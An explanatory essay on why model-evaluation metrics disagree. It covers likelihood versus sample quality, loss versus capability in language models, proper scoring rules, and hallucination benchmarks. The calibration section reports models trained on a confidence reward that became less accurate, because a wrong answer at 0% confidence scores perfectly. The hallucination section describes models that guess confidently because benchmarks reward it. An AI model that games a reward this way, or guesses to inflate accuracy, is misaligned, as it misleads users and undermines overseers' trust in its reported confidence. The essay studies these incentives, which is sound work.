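The reverse case comes from an argument by van den Oord and Dambre, which Theis and colleagues repeat. Take a model p with an excellent log-likelihood and a useless model q, such as static. Build a third model r that uses p 1% of the time and q the other 99%:

- r(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Probabilities are never negative, so dropping the second term can only make the right-hand side smaller:

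- r(x) ≥ 0.01 p(x)
- ln r(x) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100 ≈ ln p(x) − 4.61

This holds for every image, so the average log-likelihood also falls by at most 4.61 *nats*, the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms. For a small colour image with 3,072 dimensions, that is 0.0015 nats per dimension. The log-likelihoods of different models of such images can differ by thousands of nats. If p's average log-likelihood is 1,000 nats higher than a rival's, the mixture's is still at least 995 nats higher, even though 99 of every 100 samples from the mixture are static.

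The loss is relatively small because log-likelihood adds up contributions from every dimension, so differences between models grow with the size of the image. Using p only 1% of the time lowers the likelihood by at most a factor of 100, however large the image is. With only one dimension, the same 4.61 nats could reverse most comparisons, but inspecting samples also works much better in that case.

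Replacing the static with the lookup table gives a model with a good likelihood whose samples look real 99% of the time. Anyone can therefore make a model's samples look realistic without improving what it has learned about images, and doing so lowers its log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats.

### Why the mixture still classifies well

A model that produces static 99% of the time sounds worthless, but it would hardly do worse than p at recognising what is in a picture. Suppose p and q each come with a rule for predicting a label, such as "cat" or "lorry", from an image x. The mixture combines the two predictions, with weights equal to the probability that each component produced the image. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the good component is

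- α = 0.01 p(x) / (0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x))

The good component starts with odds of 1 to 99, which puts it ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, behind the bad one. A real photograph reverses those odds, because static would almost never form one by chance. If ln p(x) exceeds ln q(x) by only 20 nats, the weight on the bad component falls to about two in ten million, and for real images the gap would normally be far larger. The good component also dominates when the model removes noise from an image or fills in a missing part, because these tasks start from real data. When the model generates a sample from scratch, the component that produces it depends entirely on the initial 1-to-99 odds.

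So how good a model's samples look is a poor guide to how well it will classify. Likelihood is a better guide in this example, but only because q is bad everywhere. Likelihood covers every detail of an image, so a model can gain thousands of nats by predicting the texture of grass more accurately without learning anything that distinguishes cats from dogs.

### A substitute that ranks the truth third

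For many generative models, including GANs, nobody can compute the likelihood directly. Researchers in the early 2010s often used a *Parzen window estimate* instead. They drew samples from the model, usually 10,000, placed a small Gaussian on each one, and computed the log-likelihood of test images under the mixture of these Gaussians.

When the data has many dimensions, this estimate is far from the real log-likelihood. Theis and colleagues tried it on a Gaussian model of image patches only 6 by 6 pixels, for which the real value is easy to calculate, and found that getting close would take an infeasible number of samples. To see whether an inaccurate estimate could still rank models correctly, they also compared scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They included a deliberately crude model that used k-means, a method that divides data into groups and represents each by its average,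 to find 10,000 average digits, and then "sampled" by picking one at random.

| Source of the samples | Parzen window estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 |
| GAN | 225 |
| True distribution (real training images) | 243 |
| Moment matching network with autoencoder | 282 |
| k-means averages | 313 |

The k-means model came first and real digits came third. But the k-means model can produce only 10,000 images and gives every other image zero probability, so its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity. It probably ranked above real digits because the small Gaussians measure only closeness, and an average of similar digits lies closer to a new digit than another individual digit does.

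The Parzen estimate would rank a perfect model below a list of averages, which is a worse failing than the disagreement between likelihood and samples. The true distribution ranks first by expected log-likelihood, and its samples look perfectly real, so a researcher who relies on either of those criteria would never prefer an imitation to it. Theis and colleagues advise against using the Parzen estimate unless an application requires exactly that measure.

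### Image models that people build

The mixtures prove that no rule connecting likelihood to how samples look holds for all possible models. But nobody has a reason to build a model that produces static 99% of the time, and the two may still go together among the models researchers actually train. If they do, likelihood could be a useful guide in practice despite these exceptions.

Theis and colleagues report that Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013) found that models with higher log-likelihoods tended to produce samples that people were more likely to mistake for pieces of real images. They caution that the patches were small and that every model in the study had been trained to minimise KL divergence. Models with the same training objective differ mostly in how well they achieve it, so they are likely to improve on both criteria together. The correlation could disappear if the comparison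 included models with other objectives.

Results from later image models support this. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a model that starts from static and removes the noise step by step. They compared samples by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. A lower FID is better. When they trained on a bound for the log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images, the model needed at most 3.70 bits per dimension and had an FID of 13.5. A simplified objective, which gives more weight to the steps with the most noise, raised the bits to 3.75 but cut the FID to 3.17. An older model that generates images pixel by pixel needed only 3.03 bits, but its FID was 65.9. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the true gaps in likelihood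 may be smaller. But the 0.72-bit gap between the pixel-by-pixel model and the simplified diffusion model is about 2,200 bits per image, while the 99% mixture adds less than 7. The pixel-by-pixel model had a large advantage in likelihood despite its much worse FID.

FID is itself only a stand-in for human judgement. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the realism of generated images and found that none of 17 metrics correlated strongly with those judgements. People rated images from diffusion models as more realistic than their FID suggested, which the researchers attribute partly to the old recognition network that FID relies on. If FID does understate how good diffusion samples look, the case that likelihood and visual quality can diverge is stronger.

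The correlation that Gerhard and colleagues found therefore seems to hold among similar models with the same training objective, but it may not hold when the objectives differ. In image restoration, some conflict between accuracy and natural appearance is unavoidable, because the perception–distortion theorem limits how far a method can achieve both.

### Language models with similar loss

The mixture argument also applies to text. A language model that wrote nonsense for 99% of documents and good prose for the rest would lose at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood per document, or under 0.005 per word over 1,000 words. But this mixture would do little damage to a chatbot, because people rarely sample from one without a prompt. Like the photograph in the classification example, a prompt of a few sensible sentences leaves the nonsense component with almost no weight.

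Loss can also mislead about language models because it averages over all words, while a task may depend on very few. Suppose one word in every hundred is the answer to a question, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss falls by (ln 9)/100, or about 0.022. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss on its own code fell by about that much in a typical year from 2022 to early 2026. A second model could reduce its loss by the same amount by making every word about 2% more probable, but it would answer hardly any more questions correctly.

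In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced language models that had equal loss but performed differently on later tasks. *Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The researchers pretrained models on simplified artificial languages until their loss was as low as theoretically possible. Using a larger model improved results on later tasks, as did training for longer after the loss had stopped falling, and changing the training algorithm also made a difference. The better models had *flatter* solutions, meaning that small changes to their parameters raised the loss less. The experiments show that equal loss can hide real differences, but they provide little evidence of how large those differences are in commercial models, because real text is too complex for any model to reach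 the minimum loss.

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap among models that all have about a billion parameters. They took one language model and continued its pretraining in 50 different ways, each with 100 billion *tokens* (words or word fragments). They changed the mix of sources, filtered documents by length, and used seven training objectives, some of which trained the model to predict the next token, others to fill in blanked-out passages, and others to do both. They then *fine-tuned* every version, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, and measured the results on commonsense reasoning and two kinds of question answering.

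The researchers compared all 1,225 pairs of the fifty models. For each pair, they checked whether the model that scored better on a given indicator before fine-tuning also did better afterwards. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Indicator before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
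| Perplexity on blanked-out passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on the retrieval tasks after five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Always picking the model with the worse ordinary perplexity from each pair would have been right about two times in three. The agreement between perplexity and the final results, measured by Kendall's tau, was between about −0.34 and −0.24. A classifier that combined five indicators did better than any single indicator on two of the three task groups, but it still got about a quarter of pairs wrong.

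The training objectives probably explain much of the reversal. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, so models trained to do that have an advantage on the metric. Earlier work had found that training models to fill in blanks instead helps with fine-tuning. The study therefore resembles a comparison of GANs with likelihood-trained image models, where only some of the models were trained for the metric. It gives less reason to distrust perplexity for comparing two models with the same objective. The models were also all the same size, and the final results came after fine-tuning on a specific task, which is not how most people now use language models.

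### Loss across a wide range of models

However, Zeng and colleagues themselves note that as models grow over a wide range of sizes, lower perplexity generally goes with better results, both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning.

Statistics explain part of the contrast. Suppose loss and task scores have a correlation of −0.95 across models that vary greatly in loss, and both follow a normal distribution. The model with the lower loss then has the higher score in about 90% of pairs. In a group whose losses vary only a tenth as much, while everything else that affects the scores varies as before, the correlation weakens to −0.29 and the model with the lower loss scores higher in only 59% of pairs. The relationship between loss and ability is the same, but the differences in loss are now too small to outweigh the other influences. This effect can make loss almost uninformative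 within a narrow group, but it cannot push the share of such pairs below 50%, so the result for the 50 variants needs a further cause, such as their different objectives.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the relationship between loss and benchmark scores in 19 *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and were released from January 2025 to July 2026. All are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Ivanov computed each model's loss after pretraining, on text published after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in how the models divide text into fragments. A linear function of loss and release date accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks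 into one scale. It made little difference whether the test text was code, web pages or a miscellaneous collection, although losses on individual datasets sometimes agreed less closely.

In that formula, the index at a fixed loss rises by 6.9 points for each later year of release (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open-weight models improve overall. Loss is therefore a good guide to ability over this very wide range of sizes when models were released around the same time, but if they were released a year or more apart, the one with the lower loss can have the lower score.

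Pachocki argues for loss as a shared measure of progress because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well, and he thinks most of what AI developers do is harness the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its held-out code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that these losses measure how well models predict the next token, not how well they solve tasks, but finds it fascinating that they still follow users' perception of performance so closely.

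Thirteen models from one company are limited evidence for this. Size, data, methods and release date all changed together, so loss would fall as ability rose even if some of the gain in ability had other causes. The measurements may also be flawed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, which would change the average loss per token. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

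### Ability that the loss does not include

Mowshowitz observes that, on the same chart, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models became more capable. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The main source of that progress was *reinforcement learning*, a stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

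Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the first objection to using loss alone to limit AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside an index of general ability that Anthropic calculates. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures:

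| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. The o3 model scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

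The loss column describes the *base model*, after pretraining, while the index column describes the finished product, after all later training. The table is therefore strong evidence that a base model's loss cannot rank finished models whose developers gave them very different amounts of later training, but weak evidence that loss is a poor measure of base models. Ivanov's 19 models had all gone through training for reasoning, which may be why their losses predicted the index so much better.

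Since early 2026 the mismatch has reversed. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss suddenly began falling faster in February 2026. If loss tracked ability closely, capability indices should have risen faster too, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that they have not. METR, the research organisation that published the loss analysis, found no matching break in Epoch's index or its own.

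Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, have suggested as an explanation that models may differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks while its base loss barely changes. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from such gains and its recent progress mostly from better prediction, the indices could rise steadily while the loss first stayed nearly flat and then fell quickly. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits the table above, since o1 and o3 are reasoning models and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not.

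Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll, but the change is less clear, partly because its curve kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the slopes of the two curves are informative, not their levels.

Even on shared data, a high loss would not prove that a model is weak. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model at tasks that don't require the letter. A developer under a limit on loss might look for subtler ways to raise a model's loss without making it less capable. Even if developers complied honestly, Ivanov's estimate suggests that a limit on base-model loss would at most halve the speed of progress. This assumes that what holds for open-weight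 models also holds for the leading closed ones, which Ivanov considers far from certain.

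## How the choice of scoring rule changes the order of the same predictions

Pretraining loss and benchmark scores can rank language models differently, which is not very surprising because they come from different outputs of the model. But two metrics can also rank models differently when both score the same predictions of the same events.

### Means and medians

Suppose a train is 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 minutes late on five days. The mean delay is 4 minutes and the median, the middle value, is 2. Forecasting 4 minutes every day gives an average squared error of 20.8, and forecasting 2 gives 24.8. The average absolute error is 3.6 minutes for the forecast of 4 and 2.8 minutes for the forecast of 2. The mean therefore ranks first by squared error, and the median ranks first by absolute error.

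Lowering the forecast from 4 to 3 brings it a minute closer to four of the five delays and a minute further from the fifth, so the absolute error falls. It keeps falling until the forecast reaches the median, where as many delays lie above it as below. Squared error grows faster the further the forecast is from an outcome, so the 13-minute delay has more influence, and the forecast that minimizes squared error is the mean.

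Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price to show how a mismatched metric can mislead. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows the process that generates the price and forecasts the true mean every day. Two others ignore the process: the "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Percentage error divides the absolute error by the actual price, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

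| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (as a ratio) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician is the most skilled of the three but comes first on only one metric. The simulated price is the square of a normally distributed number, so its median is 0.455 times its mean. If the statistician had known that absolute error would decide the ranking, they could have forecast the median, scored 0.86 and come first. Percentage error becomes very large when the actual price is close to zero, but a forecaster can keep it to about 1 by always forecasting a price close to zero. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error.

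Gneiting advises evaluators to announce the metric in advance, or to ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a metric that is consistent for it. Forecasters often get neither a metric nor a specific quantity to predict. Patton points out that the Livingston survey, the oldest continuous survey of economists' expectations, asks only for "your forecast" of inflation.

### Proper scoring rules

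A forecaster who gives probabilities avoids the choice between mean and median, but someone still has to score the probabilities. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Two common strictly proper rules, for events with two possible outcomes, use the probability p that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred:

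- Brier score = average of (1 − p)²
- log loss = average of −ln p

Lower is better for both. Log loss is the same quantity as the loss of a language model.

To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports r. The expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if r equals q. With log loss, reporting r instead of q raises the expected score by the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is also zero only for an honest report.

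The average of 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, is not a proper score, because forecasters can improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. If a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely and reports a probability of r, the expected score is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster would do best by setting r to 1 and claiming that rain is certain.

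### Two forecasters and ten events

Forecaster A gives the true outcome a probability of 0.99 for nine events and 0.01 for the tenth. Forecaster B gives the true outcome a probability of 0.8 for eight events and 0.4 for the other two. Accuracy is the share of events for which the forecaster gave the true outcome a probability above 0.5.

| Metric | A | B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | A |
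| Brier score | 0.098 | 0.104 | A |
| Log loss | 0.470 | 0.362 | B |

A's one mistake adds 0.98 to its Brier total, out of a maximum of 1 per prediction. Even if A had assigned a probability of 100% every time, its average Brier score would have been 0.1, still better than B's. Under log loss, the same mistake adds 4.61, nearly all of A's total of 4.70, and a probability of 100% would have made the loss infinite. If A had assigned 90% every time instead of 99%, it would have beaten B on both rules, with an average Brier score of 0.090 and an average log loss of 0.325.

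The Brier score and log loss weight decisions differently. Suppose a homeowner leaves whenever the forecast probability of a flood exceeds a threshold c. If leaving needlessly carries a loss of c and staying through a flood carries a loss of 1 − c, then c is the best threshold when the forecasts are accurate. The average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally, is exactly half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)) instead gives exactly the log loss. That weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1%, so log loss depends far more than the Brier score on decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, if A gave a flood a 1% chance, B gave it 40%, and the flood came, a homeowner with a 2% threshold would have left using B's forecast but stayed using A's.

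*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear criterion for preferring one proper rule to another, although users who know which mistakes matter most to them have a reason to prefer one. Ten events are also too few to say much about either forecaster. Even if A's 99% probabilities were exactly right, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one mistake in ten forecasts.

### When proper rules must agree

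More data does not always remove the disagreement between scoring rules. Suppose it rains on 5% of days, and one forecaster always says 0.1% while another always says 12%. The first is off by 4.9 percentage points and the second by 7, so the first has the better expected Brier score. But 0.1% is also 50 times too low, which log loss penalizes heavily, so the second has the better expected log loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and describes this as unavoidable.

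If Patton's three conditions for agreement hold (correct models, no estimation error and nested information), all proper rules also rank two probability forecasters in the same order. The two rain forecasters don't meet the first condition, because neither 0.1% nor 12% is the right probability given what they know.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) uses different scoring rules to rank the same five simulated forecasters. Three made ideal use of increasing amounts of information. The other two had as much information as the best informed of the three, but one was too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. Two strictly proper rules ranked the ideal forecasters by how much information they had and placed the best informed one first overall, but an improper rule placed the pessimistic forecaster first.

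Real forecasters rarely meet the conditions under which all loss functions consistent for the mean give the same ranking. Patton compared inflation forecasts by US Federal Reserve staff, professional forecasters and consumers. The Fed staff came first and the consumers last by squared error, but the order changed under other loss functions that are also consistent for the mean and penalise errors in one direction more heavily. Patton therefore thinks that half of Gneiting's advice, asking forecasters for a specific quantity such as the mean, is too weak because it still leaves infinitely many loss functions to choose from. Patton wants survey designers to tell forecasters exactly which one they will use.

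### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide which day to take an umbrella. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Another forecaster, who says 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one, is badly calibrated, since it always rains after a forecast of 90%, but has perfect accuracy and a Brier score of 0.01.

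*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) explains that proper rules combine calibration with *sharpness*, which is how far the forecasts move away from a vague middle value. Measuring calibration alone leaves out sharpness. Calibration also matters in debates about fairness, where people may want a risk score to be calibrated for every group.

Even different formulas for calibration can rank the same models differently. In the ten-event example, A's average confidence is 9 points above its accuracy and B's is 4 points below, so B ranks first. Grouping the forecasts by stated confidence and averaging the gaps puts A first. B was right all eight times at 80% confidence and wrong both times at 60%, which gives an average gap of 28 points, while A's gap is still 9.

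Language models show that calibration has little to do with accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in 2026, points out that a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. A model that was always right but reported 0% confidence would have the largest possible error. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, every model scored below 30% on accuracy in mid-2025, and most were far too confident, with calibration errors above 70%.

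This problem can arise when developers train models to report accurate confidence. Suppose a model thinks its best answer is 70% likely to be right. If it gives that answer and honestly reports 70%, its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%, it gets a perfect score of 0. The Brier score rewards honest confidence in a given answer, but it can also reward choosing a wrong answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes experiments in which some models became less accurate and declined to answer more often, which was graded as wrong. The paper attributes this to the easy reward for low confidence. A logarithmic reward scaled to remove that incentive did not have this effect.

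### Why guessing pays

Most language-model benchmarks ask for an answer without a probability. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p therefore scores p points on average by guessing and zero by declining to answer. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four dominant benchmarks still gave no credit for declining.

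SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, records declined answers separately from incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says an ideal model would give many correct answers and few incorrect ones, but people often quote only the accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

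| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, two percentage points ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gives wrong answers almost three times as often. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini first.

The older model, o4-mini, probably led because it guessed. The 2026 paper repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini, and o4-mini again led on accuracy, by 20.6% to 16.0%. When both models were instructed to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. The instruction hardly affected o4-mini, which was already guessing almost every time.

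In the same paper, four larger models answered the SimpleQA questions, and each set of answers was scored with and without a one-point penalty for errors. The shares of wrong and missing answers below are calculated from those two scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 |
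| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 |

The penalty for wrong answers moves Claude Opus 4.5 from last place to second. Its two-point lead over GPT-5 is no larger than expected from noise, but the penalty clearly removes GPT-5's 12-point advantage. Gemini 3 Pro has the most correct answers and the fewest wrong ones, so it stays first whatever the size of the penalty. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is better evidence about the metrics than about the models.

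The choice of metric can also determine whether a change looks like an improvement. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its penalised score rose from 5 to 28. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained on the penalised score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change for all four.

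### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t. Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9.

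*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. The research company Artificial Analysis publishes three rankings from the same answers. At the start of November 2026, each had a different leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

| Metric | First place | Score |
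|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Net score (correct minus wrong) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 came third on the net score, with 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable would therefore rank above Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

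The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so it is a poor guide to how often a user will see a false answer. A model that gets 90% of questions right and 5% wrong has a rate of 50%, while one that gets 50% right and 5% wrong has a rate of 10%, though both give false answers equally often. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In an earlier version of its standings, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%.

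Models can improve on one metric without getting worse on another. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A model that gets better at detecting when its guesses are likely to be wrong can abstain mainly on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

### Objections to penalties

It is hard to justify one penalty for wrong answers across all uses, because some errors do more harm than others. An invented meaning for an acronym, for example, usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. This is one reason Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty. A single model could then rank first whatever the penalty, by adjusting how often it answers. When the penalty is hidden, models can't adjust to it, and raising it can move a cautious model ahead of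 one that guesses more often.

But people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, as the 2026 paper acknowledges. A test with stated penalties may therefore measure how well a model follows scoring instructions more than how it behaves for ordinary users. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, deducts four points per error without telling the systems, in order to measure how products behave as sold. The AA-Omniscience prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

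Models also respond too weakly to stated penalties. In the 2026 paper, all four larger models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but they remained overconfident. With penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with penalties of up to 100 points and calls its experiment a study of "penalty-blind" prompting.

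Training with a penalty for errors can make a model more cautious, but it usually teaches only one level of caution. If every error loses λ points during training, the model learns to answer when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), and a user who would penalize errors differently generally needs to retrain it or use another model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt, and reports that this largely preserves their general abilities.

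Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined also ignores some differences between them. "Probably 1912, but I'm not sure" falls between a confident claim and a refusal, and getting a date wrong by a day is usually less serious than getting it wrong by a century. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores such differences, but argue that it is better than using only right and wrong.

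It is also unclear how much benchmarks contribute to guessing. The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but not how strongly the tests have shaped any particular model. OpenAI says that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, through the incentives they give developers. Changing the scoring would remove a reason to prefer models that guess, but developers would still have to teach models to recognise when they are likely to be wrong.

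## Criteria that no model can satisfy fully at the same time

All proper scoring rules favour a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, but some other criteria conflict even for a perfect model.

For a few pairs of criteria, there is a mathematical proof that no model can get the best possible score on both. Most pairs do not conflict in this way. An accurate model may be slow, but a model can be both accurate and fast. For example, AI weather models make a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, and they often have a lower average error than physics-based models that need a supercomputer.

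### Accurate restorations and realistic ones

One such proof concerns programs that restore damaged images, for example by removing noise or enlarging a small photograph. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, distinguish two criteria. *Distortion* is how much a restored image differs from the original. *Perceptual quality* is how much the restored images look like real ones, whether or not they match the originals. If X is the original, Y the damaged version and X̂ the restoration made from Y, then

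- distortion = average of Δ(X, X̂), where Δ measures the difference between two images, such as squared error
- perceptual index = d(p_X, p_X̂), where d measures the distance between the distribution of real images and that of restored ones

Lower values are better for both. An index of zero means that restored images have the same distribution as real ones, so nobody can tell them apart. One possible choice for d is the *total variation distance*, which ranges from 0 to 1. An ideal inspector who sees one image, equally likely to be real or restored, then identifies it correctly with probability (1 + d)/2.

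The best perceptual index that any method can achieve with a distortion of at most D is

- P(D) = minimum of d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to average Δ(X, X̂) ≤ D

Allowing more distortion can't make the best available index worse. Blau and Michaeli also proved that P(D) is convex for most common choices of d. If the most accurate method is not perfectly realistic, the curve therefore falls until it reaches zero, and it is steepest where distortion is lowest. A method on the falling part can reduce its distortion only by becoming less realistic. The theorem holds for every Δ, not only for squared error, which researchers had often blamed for blurry restorations and tried to replace. The trade-off tends to be milder, though, for measures that compare the content of images instead of individual pixels.

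Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the damaged image gives no information about which. Guessing 0 gives a squared error of 1, the lowest possible average, but no real pixel is 0, so the inspector always spots the guess. Drawing +1 or −1 at random always looks real, but the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. A method that draws with probability q and otherwise guesses 0 has an average error of 1 + q and a total variation distance of 1 − q. No method can do better, so the lowest possible distance at an average error D between 1 and 2 is P(D) = 2 − D. At an error of 1.5, the inspector is right 75% of the time.

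An image restoration method can achieve perfect realism with at most twice the minimum expected squared error. Given the damaged image, the possible originals have some variance V around their mean, and guessing the mean gives the minimum expected squared error, V. If the method instead draws one of the possible originals at random, the guess and the true original are independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is 2V.

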